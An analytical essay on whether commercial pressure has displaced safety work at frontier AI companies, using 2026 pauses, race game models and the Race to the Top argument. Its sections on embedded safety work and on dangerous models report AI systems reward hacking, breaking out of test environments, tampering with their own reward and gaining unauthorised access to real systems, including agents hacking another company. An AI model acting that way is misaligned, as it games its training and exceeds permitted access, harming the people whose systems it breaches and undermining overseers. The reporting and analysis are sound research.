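# Has AI safety lost priority at AI companies? The positions and the evidence

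## What it would mean for safety to lose priority

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their safety work is meant to prevent harm from these models. Critics say that commercial pressure has made this work a lower priority. The companies answer that it has grown, and that they now delay models for safety's sake. Both sides can cite events from 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Because Anthropic both loosened its pledge and later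 delayed training, whether safety has gained or lost priority there depends on what "priority" means.

### The companies, and the path to release

The argument is mostly about five companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which makes Grok. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded those five and four more: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. There is more public information about some of these companies than others. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the institute's questionnaire, and the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. It is hard to argue that safety has lost priority at a company that never visibly prioritized it, so claims about "AI companies" tend to be about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google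 DeepMind.

A model passes through roughly six stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers first collect and clean the training data. They then pretrain the model, which is the first and largest stage of training. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text and picks up broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The industry calls computing power "compute", whether it is used to train, test or run a model. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. They then build the model into a product, with additions such as web access and filters for harmful requests. The next stage is deployment, which can be internal, where the company's own staff use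 the model, or external, where customers do. Developers then monitor the model and update it.

A company can stop at any of these points, and in 2026 companies stopped at several. Anthropic's November delay came before pretraining. OpenAI's August pause came during post-training. It halted reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In September OpenAI held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. A company can also reverse a release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that in 2025 it had rolled back a GPT-4o update because it made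 the model flatter users too much.

At OpenAI, safety staff test the model and write reports on its abilities and safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the reports and recommends what to do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, executives, who also answer for revenue, can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The framework also requires OpenAI to have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with "High" dangerous abilities, and during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The rule for Critical models became relevant in August, when OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its coming Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

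Authority over deployment is less clearly defined at other companies. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Its reviewers noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment, and they found no defined decision-maker at xAI.

A model's release used to be the obvious place to look for a conflict between safety and speed. It is less so now, because companies use new models internally to help build the next ones, so a model can speed up AI development before it is released. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. ABC News reported that METR estimated the company was improving its models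 at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that its researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their safety tests only after its own staff were already using the model widely.

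### What counts as safety work

Alignment researchers try to make models do what people intend, partly through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Other staff test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Others build safeguards against misuse, for example by training a model to refuse such requests and adding filters for the ones it fails to refuse. Security teams protect a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft and limit what the model itself can access. Staff also monitor what models do in training and in use so that someone can step in if needed.

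There is no agreed definition of what counts as safety work. In August, OpenAI described its own system as monitoring, alignment and security. In a questionnaire, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to separate "immediate product safety" from forward-looking research and to count the technical staff on each team. Z.ai answered "ten or more", while OpenAI and Anthropic listed teams without headcounts.

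Safety work is harder to separate from capability work, which makes models more able, faster or cheaper. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the model for the kind they prefer. The institute reasonably lists this as an example of product safety, since developers use it to teach a model to refuse requests such as how to poison someone. But they also use it to teach the model to follow instructions, which a commercial product needs to do. A company can truthfully report a very large safety effort if it counts all of this training, or a small one if it counts only work with no commercial use. The problem is probably getting worse, because Bengio and colleagues find that capability gains come increasingly from post-training, the stage where this mixed-purpose training happens.

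One rough test of whether work counts as safety is whether the company would still do it if nobody feared harm from its models. Checking whether a model can help make a pathogen clearly counts by this test, and instruction-following mostly does not. Security is harder to classify because stolen weights are both a danger and a commercial loss.

*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to safety projects. If their work changes, this is a real transfer of skilled labour. But a count of staff by team name would show the same increase in safety staff if they changed teams and kept doing the same work.

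A company's use of compute for safety can also grow without the company caring more about safety. 刘 reported that OpenAI estimates monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. If OpenAI doubled that activity, the compute used for monitoring would roughly double too.

### Four readings of "priority"

As that last case shows, people can mean two things by "priority". *Amount* is how much staff, money or compute goes to safety, and *share* is that amount as a fraction of the company's total. Outsiders mostly have descriptions of the share rather than figures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but gave no figure. The share also depends on which resource is measured. A company could devote a tenth of its researchers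 to safety but a fiftieth of its compute.

Safety has *precedence* if it wins when it conflicts with speed or revenue. This sense is closest to the everyday meaning of "priority", which is the thing a person will not give up for something else. A company can write precedence into its rules. When OpenAI restructured, state attorneys general secured a requirement that the directors of its new for-profit corporation consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Such a rule is tested only when a decision costs the company money.

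*Adequacy* is whether the effort is enough for the risk. Assessing it requires judging the danger as well as the company, so people who agree on every fact about budgets can still disagree about adequacy. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called Anthropic's plan for the most extreme risks "sensible but entirely inadequate". Amodei conceded part of this point in the same September essay, arguing that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities.

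An invented company shows how far apart amount, share and precedence can drift. Call it Tarn.

| Tarn | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 400 | 2,000 |
| Staff on safety | 60 | 160 |
| Safety staff as a share of technical staff | 15% | 8% |
| Launches that safety staff asked to delay | 4 | 4 |
| Launches that executives then delayed | 1 | 3 |

Tarn's press office can truthfully announce that its safety staff has more than doubled, while critics can point out that safety's share of the workforce has nearly halved. The safety staff won one argument in four in 2024 and now win three in four, though they may feel that nobody outside the company has noticed. If they have learned to object only when they expect to win, their win rate will rise without any gain in influence. Losing one argument over the company's flagship model could also matter more than winning three over minor updates.

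The table doesn't show whether Tarn has enough safety staff, and no row could. Suppose Tarn's 2024 model could write short programs and its 2026 model can break into a well-defended network unaided. Then 160 people may fall further short of what is needed than 60 did, even though Tarn's safety staff are better off on two of the table's three measures.

### Lost since when?

"Lost" implies an earlier time when safety had the priority, and the answer changes with the time one picks.

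At the start of 2023, companies had hardly begun to publish safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI created its Safety Advisory Group late that year, in the first, trial version of its framework. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such documents in 2025. Measured from early 2023, formal safety processes have grown a great deal, even if one doubts how well they work.

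The picture is gloomier if the comparison starts in 2024, and the starting month matters. That May, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems aligned with their intended objectives, less than a year after creating it. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the team's two leaders left and that the company set up a safety committee of its board. A comparison that starts in April counts the loss of that team, while a June start leaves it out. With either start, the comparison can also include the pause pledges that several companies had made by then and have since weakened.

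The evidence from early 2026 onward is mixed, sometimes within a single month. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports that the company also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the team's duties to other groups. Legal requirements also make this period harder to interpret, because a company can meet them without ranking safety any higher. In May OpenAI (2026) published an explanation of how its practices match emerging requirements in California and the European Union.

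The dates also partly explain the contrast between July and November. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay. Its finding that pledges had weakened can be accurate even though companies later held back, because the two concern different months and different senses of priority: what companies promised, and what they did when safety slowed them down.

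### Three positions

Critics such as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argue that a race for market share and investors' money shapes the companies' incentives, and that safety gives way to that race. Amodei (2026), arguing the companies' side in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that a leading developer can keep safety a high priority, give up revenue for it when necessary, and draw rivals into what he calls a "Race to the Top". Others hold that a company may sincerely prioritize safety and still fall short, because the danger is growing faster than any one company can match.

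## The case that commercial pressure has displaced safety

In the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio asks the researchers he taught and those who learned from his work to quit if they care most about safety. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning and led the *International AI Safety Report*. He writes that "AI safety research has been deprioritized" and that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of "making the next model easier to ship".

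Bengio attributes much of this to the position of the chief executives. He acknowledges that they face "real constraints from shareholders, from profit incentives" and from the race they believe they are running. He said more bluntly at a summit in Copenhagen that companies race even when "led by people with goodwill", because "it's a question of survival", according to *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, a quotation published by CEOInterviews.

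He has a stake in this, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI and wants to hire the people he is addressing. He also gives no figures for how far safety research has fallen. But some people who have worked at Anthropic describe the same pressure. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first". Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high".

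### The argument in four steps

1. The company that releases first earns much more than the one that follows.
2. A company's rivals and the public share the benefits of its safety work, and those benefits are hard to measure.
3. Managers put staff and money into work whose results they can measure.
4. So safety gives way when it slows a release, whatever the company's leaders believe.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why being first might be profitable. Users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, which attracts more users. A company with a better internal model can build the next one faster. Customers who have built an assistant into their work also find it costly to switch. But critics of the race metaphor, writing for the legal publication Lawfare, argue that AI products show few of the network effects that keep a first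 mover dominant, and that rivals quickly copy what a leader discovers. If they are right, being first is worth less than the companies think. That would weaken the case for racing, but companies would still race if they believed being first was valuable enough.

The claim that companies share the benefits of safety is easier to defend. A serious accident at one company could bring new restrictions or a loss of public trust for all of them, and the worst accidents would hurt everyone. A company that prevents such an accident pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Choi and colleagues assume that a company is liable for only some of the harm its model does, and that testing before release gives an imperfect signal of whether the model is safe.

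### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are about to release competing models. The first to release earns 100 and the second earns 40. If they move at the same speed, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to earn 70. Taking care costs a company 10. A company that hurries might cause an accident, and that risk gives each company an expected loss of 15.

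If both are careful, each gets 70 − 10 = 60. If both hurry, each gets 70 − 15 − 15 = 40. If only Alder hurries, it gets 100 − 15 = 85, while Birch gets 40 − 10 − 15 = 15.

| Payoffs (Alder, Birch) | Birch is careful | Birch hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Alder is careful | 60, 60 | 15, 85 |
| Alder hurries | 85, 15 | 40, 40 |

Alder does better by hurrying, whatever Birch does. If Birch is careful, Alder gets 85 by hurrying rather than 60, and if Birch hurries, Alder gets 40 rather than 15. Birch faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 40 each, when they could have had 60 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies can understand it and still hurry, unless something binds them both to be careful.

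Hurrying gains Alder 25 in either case. It brings in 30 in expected sales and saves 10 on care, minus 15 for the accident it might cause. The companies hurry mainly because releasing first brings more sales. If each earned 70 regardless of who released first, hurrying would save 10 and lose 15, so both would be careful. Making Alder pay for Birch's accident losses as well as its own would help less, because hurrying would then cost Alder 30 in accidents but still gain it 10 overall.

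If the leaders of both companies came to believe that accidents were much worse than they had thought, and the expected loss rose from 15 to 38, each company would still do slightly better by hurrying. It would earn 62 instead of 60 if its rival were careful, and lose 6 instead of 8 if its rival hurried. Both companies would now lose money by racing, but dropping out would be worse, because a company with no product would still lose 38 to its rival's accident.

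Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find the same pattern in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a fuller model in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the market in the model passes a critical size, companies race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

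In the game, once the expected loss exceeds 40, each company does better by being careful, even if its rival hurries. So "whatever the company's leaders believe" is too strong, though leaders may have to be very worried about the danger before their beliefs change what the company does.

### More rivals, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races builds on or disputes. In the model, *n* teams each choose a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest-scoring team builds the first powerful AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

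Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, so a high *µ* means that capability counts for more than cutting corners. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains ε*se*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

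*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* and *e* both set to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Adding a team makes each team less likely to win, so each has less to lose by being reckless.

With the same settings, if every team knows everyone's capability, the risk rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The strongest team always wins in this case, but it can be only as safe as its lead allows, because if it took more care, the runner-up would cut corners to overtake it. The lead tends to be small when there are many teams. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win a large contest.

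The finding about knowledge depends on the teams choosing once, without being able to react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time, and reaches the opposite conclusion. If a company can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it has more reason to break a mutual slowdown. This setup seems closer to the real industry, where companies release models often and adjust to each other's releases. The result also suggests that secrecy about internal models makes a slowdown harder to maintain.

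Companies that would prefer to pause together may also keep going because they distrust each other. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so", he replied, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models two companies that would each rather stop if the other did. In the model, both keep going until disaster if each has too little trust that its rival is rational. The same can happen if each is slow to detect that the other has stopped, because a company that stops then gets no quick response from its rival.

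A little experimental evidence supports the idea that competitive pressure affects people's safety choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a participant's position in a short, stylised race and to the opponent's behaviour. These findings came from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered. Participants' unsafe choices also put only themselves at risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people neglect harm to others.

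### A larger safety budget in a faster race

Most of the argument so far treats speed and safety as competing for the same effort. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead models how fast companies choose to go when safety's share of computing power is fixed at 5%. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 6%.

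These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of competition to produce that choice. The model therefore can't establish that competition is what drives real companies.

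It does show why a bigger safety budget might disappoint critics. When Gan raises safety's share from 5% to 25% at every company but lets them keep racing, the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 53.6%. If the companies coordinate their speed, the risk is 4.1%. In the terms of the previous section, the amount and share going to safety could both grow fivefold while safety still lacked precedence over speed. Gan similarly criticizes the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop, so each company still gains as much from going faster.

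### Managers fund what they can measure

The race models treat each company as a single decision-maker. In practice, many managers decide where staff and money go, and safety can lose out to other work even if the company has no rival.

Capability work quickly produces numbers, such as benchmark scores, users and revenue. Successful safety work prevents accidents, but it is hard to prove that they would have happened. Suppose a manager can bring a release forward by a week, worth $10 million, by moving a team from safety testing to product work. The move raises the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 2%. The added risk costs the company $20 million on average, twice what the earlier release is worth. But in 98 years out of 100 there is no accident, and the manager's record shows only an early release. If the company promotes people on such records, other managers will learn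 to do the same, even if nobody at the top has decided that safety matters less.

This part of the case has the least direct evidence, since companies rarely publish how they set managers' targets. It also suggests something narrower than a general decline in safety work. Managers can count how often a model refuses harmful requests, and customers may care about the result, so that kind of work could grow. Research on problems that future models might pose would be more likely to shrink. A visible accident can also lead managers to give safety more weight. Benton recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, which gave managers a concrete example of the harm that could result from weak safeguards.

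### What should follow if the critics are right

The race models compare competing companies with coordinating ones. They can explain why safety gets too little attention, but they don't show that it gets less in 2026 than it did in 2023. They would explain a decline only if the pressure had also grown. Investors are one plausible source of added pressure. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

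If commercial pressure is displacing safety, total safety spending may still rise, because the companies are growing and some safety work helps to sell models. But the share of spending that goes to safety work with no commercial use should fall, especially when a rival catches up or a launch is near. If that share held steady or rose under those conditions, it would count against the critics.

If commercial pressure has displaced safety, companies would make firm safety promises while keeping them doesn't hurt their business, then weaken them as models approach the thresholds that would trigger them. Companies have already loosened several pause pledges, which fits this prediction. If a company kept a promise that hurt its business after its rivals had refused to match it, that would be evidence against this view.

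If commercial pressure has displaced safety, boards would seldom use their powers over safety to block a profitable release. One documented case of directors blocking a major launch over the chief executive's objections would be strong evidence against the critics, and several would be hard for them to explain. A board that never objects is harder to interpret, because executives may drop risky plans before the directors see them.

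If commercial pressure has displaced safety, delays should be short and cost the company little. They should come mostly when a company has a comfortable lead, when its rivals are also slowing down, or after an embarrassing accident. A voluntary delay may also have little to do with safety. Choi and colleagues find that a company sometimes waits so that a rival's release will reveal whether the technology is safe. The strongest evidence against this view would be a company that was behind, delayed anyway, and lost customers as a result. If critics would dismiss even that as marketing, their claim can't be tested.

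## The case that safety has kept or gained priority

The companies don't deny that they are racing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has made the fullest case for their side, concedes that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real". But he argues that competition can also push companies towards safety, because potential hires and business customers may prefer a careful company.

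### The Race to the Top

Amodei calls this the Race to the Top. It has four steps:

1. A company adopts a responsible practice and shows that it can still compete.
2. Some recruits, and sometimes customers, choose the company because of that practice.
3. Rivals learn why they lost those people and adopt the practice too.
4. Risk falls across the industry, even at companies whose leaders care less about it.

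Amodei's main example is recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have mentioned it. He says customers have a similar effect, but only "sometimes". He also expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, which could happen without pressure from customers or recruits.

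The history of safety frameworks fits this account. Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards, and TIME's *Inside Anthropic* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later released similar policies. But all three companies faced pressure from the same governments and worried researchers, so the other two might have written such policies anyway. If rivals do copy Anthropic, they may also follow it in weakening commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, according to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. By July, the Future of Life Institute had reported weaker pledges at three rivals, though some of them may have weakened theirs before Anthropic did.

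Amodei admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". *Two Anthropics* gives the usual reason for accepting that acceleration, which is that companies that care less about safety would otherwise set the pace. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. That suggests Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence, but nobody has measured how much.

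Speeding up the field is part of Anthropic's strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement and that the company expects to lose to rivals without it. He also concluded in October that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. That was too pessimistic, since Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next training run a month later.

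### Adding a premium to the game

In the game with Alder and Birch, each company gained 25 by hurrying, whatever its rival did. The Race to the Top adds a reward for care. Customers might pay more for a careful company's product, or good researchers might accept lower salaries to work there. Suppose this reward is worth 30. Its effect depends on who receives it and where the money comes from.

| Alder's payoff | Both careful | Only Alder careful | Only Alder hurries | Both hurry |
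|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premium | 60 | 15 | 85 | 40 |
| Every careful company earns 30 more | 90 | 45 | 85 | 40 |
| Only the more careful company earns 30 more | 60 | 45 | 85 | 40 |
| The more careful company takes 30 from its rival | 60 | 45 | 55 | 40 |

If every careful company earns the premium, Alder does better by being careful. It gets 90 rather than 85 if Birch is careful, and 45 rather than 40 if Birch hurries. Any premium above 25 has this effect, so both companies end up careful.

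If only the more careful company earns the premium, neither earns it when both are careful. If Birch is careful, Alder gets 60 by being careful too and 85 by hurrying, so it hurries. If Birch hurries, Alder does better by being careful, which gets it 45 rather than 40. One company therefore ends up careful while the other hurries, and the Race to the Top stops at its third step because rivals never copy the careful company.

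The companies' case holds again if a careful company earns its premium by taking customers or staff from a less careful rival. If Birch is careful, Alder now earns only 55 by hurrying, because it loses customers or staff worth 30 to Birch, but it earns 60 by being careful too. Both companies therefore choose care, even though neither collects a premium when both are careful.

This last version applies well to recruits, because few people can do frontier research and someone who joins Anthropic is no longer available to OpenAI. It applies less well to customers, because some businesses buy from both companies.

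### What customers pay for

Reliability is the most obvious thing a careful company can sell. Businesses increasingly use AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has warned that their errors compound, Computer Weekly reported. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. Raising the per-step rate to 99.9% increases that to 90%. A company that sells agents therefore has a commercial reason to study why its models go wrong.

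Business customers say they want reliable and secure AI. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 decision-makers from the first half of 2026, in which 55% of organisations named reliability and hallucinations (falsehoods a model presents as fact) as a top difficulty in adopting AI, and 53% named privacy and security. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits Anthropic's focus on safety with helping it win over big businesses.

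Safety is hard to separate from the other reasons customers might like Claude. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* attributes the spread of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to its ability to reason through many steps of software development, and notes that some organisations pulled back because of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over its rivals in June largely to its early focus on business customers. A reputation for safety also doesn't guarantee a lead in every market. In an August survey of 162 businesses, reported in Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026), 33% named OpenAI as their main platform for building agents, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic.

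Customers' reactions to inconvenient safety measures are a better test. For its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, Anthropic required that prompts and answers be stored for 30 days so that it could detect misuse. According to *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026), some businesses that handle confidential documents or source code couldn't accept this. Mowshowitz lists the rule among the reasons that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, alongside unpopular models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. Revenue still grew 45% in three months, so it is hard to tell how much revenue the rule cost Anthropic.

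On 1 September Anthropic announced a redesign, developed with more than 100 customers, that would keep the records in cloud storage controlled by the customer (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, 2026). Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor with no retention. In late November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep the records on their own servers.

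Anthropic can fairly say that it found a way to keep monitoring for misuse. But it gave up the stored records for some customers before the replacement existed, so for a time it put those customers' wishes first on this point. The reason is that customers bear the privacy risk of monitoring. It can protect them if someone steals their login details, but much of the benefit goes to strangers whom a misused model might harm.

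This supports the main criticism in *Don't rely on a race to the top*, that competition corrects the faults customers notice but can't be relied on to correct the rest. A bank will pay for an agent that doesn't corrupt its accounts, but it gains little when the same model refuses to help someone make a pathogen. The premium could easily exceed 25 for reliability and be negative for monitoring.

### What recruits and investors reward

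The evidence on recruits is mostly Amodei's own account. He has seen thousands of hires and is well placed to know what they say, but he gives no acceptance rates, and he asks recruits to pass on the message that rivals hear. Anthropic's valuation also reached $380 billion by February 2026, which gave anyone it offered shares another reason to join. The resignations over safety are some independent evidence that staff will act on the issue, and they suggest that Anthropic can lose people over it as well as gain them.

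Investors seem to have demanded little on safety. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month it dropped its pause commitment. An outside rater had already judged its safety policy "weak", and the company's value later rose by more than $900 billion.

### Safety inside the research teams

OpenAI argues that safety staff achieve more when they work alongside the people who build the models. After it put its safety teams under a joint head of research and safety in July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the aim was to give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* contrasts this with treating safety as a final check before release. In August, OpenAI denied having disbanded its Preparedness team. It told The Next Web that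 research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety systems (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

The best evidence for this argument comes from Anthropic. Some reinforcement learning tasks contain flaws that let a model collect the reward without doing the work, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that such flaws contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour in Anthropic's models. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much better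 in the same cybersecurity simulations.

A separate department could discover this behaviour by testing the finished model, but the people who write the training tasks are better placed to remove its cause. In the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its main training mix and asked the staff who had built them to help fix them. A count of people in safety teams would miss this kind of safety work. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap similarly says that many of the company's safety goals need different departments to work together.

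Critics of OpenAI's reorganisation worry that a safety team that reports to the head of research has less independence, and probably less power to delay a launch. Anthropic's experience gives them some support too. It required each repaired environment to pass a fresh review before training resumed, rather than simply trusting the builders' fixes. Even so, some human reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings from the automated monitors, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The case for putting safety staff in research teams is strong for finding and fixing faults, but much weaker for deciding whether to release a model. A company could put safety staff in research teams and still keep a separate body for release decisions.

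### Dangerous models threaten their makers

A company that loses control of its model may be among the first to suffer. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic says it now has to guard against its own models breaking out of its systems, as well as against thieves stealing the models' weights.

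The company had begun to act on this before the incidents. In April its security team started a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Not all of this was a sacrifice, since customers want reliability and privacy, but the company clearly put protection ahead of new products before a public embarrassment forced it to.

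An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures by AI agents to hurt Anthropic through lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower deployments and lost trust among businesses. Suppose that, in the game, such harms add 12 to what a hurrying company expects to lose, and that every careful company earns a premium of 15. Neither alone outweighs the 25 that hurrying gains, but together they come to 27. The companies' arguments could therefore succeed together even if each is too weak alone.

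A company's interest in control still covers only harm that affects the company itself. This may be why the companies also ask for rules that would bind their rivals. Hassabis has proposed a US standards body that would test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but later a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements.

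A company might make such requests because it wants to be careful but would fall behind competitors if it were careful alone, or because it wants simpler regulation. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI supports federal evaluations of the most capable models, and also wants the federal framework to override state laws on the same risks. Backing a rule that would delay its own next launch would be stronger evidence that it prioritizes safety.

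### What would count against the companies

If Amodei is right, rivals should copy safety practices after losing recruits or customers over them, and before a law requires it. Anthropic voluntarily committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. If other companies give evaluators the same access, that would support his account, although the September White House accord encouraged similar steps and could also explain the change. If Anthropic keeps winning recruits and its rivals still don't follow, the third step of his account has failed.

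Hiring records could show whether the premium exists. If it does, a company that weakens a safety promise should lose candidates to one that kept it, even when the two offer similar pay. If candidates choose on pay alone, the strongest version of the companies' case loses its main support. Among customers, the equivalent evidence would be businesses staying with a supplier whose safeguards inconvenience them for other people's benefit. The dispute over stored prompts is already some evidence against this.

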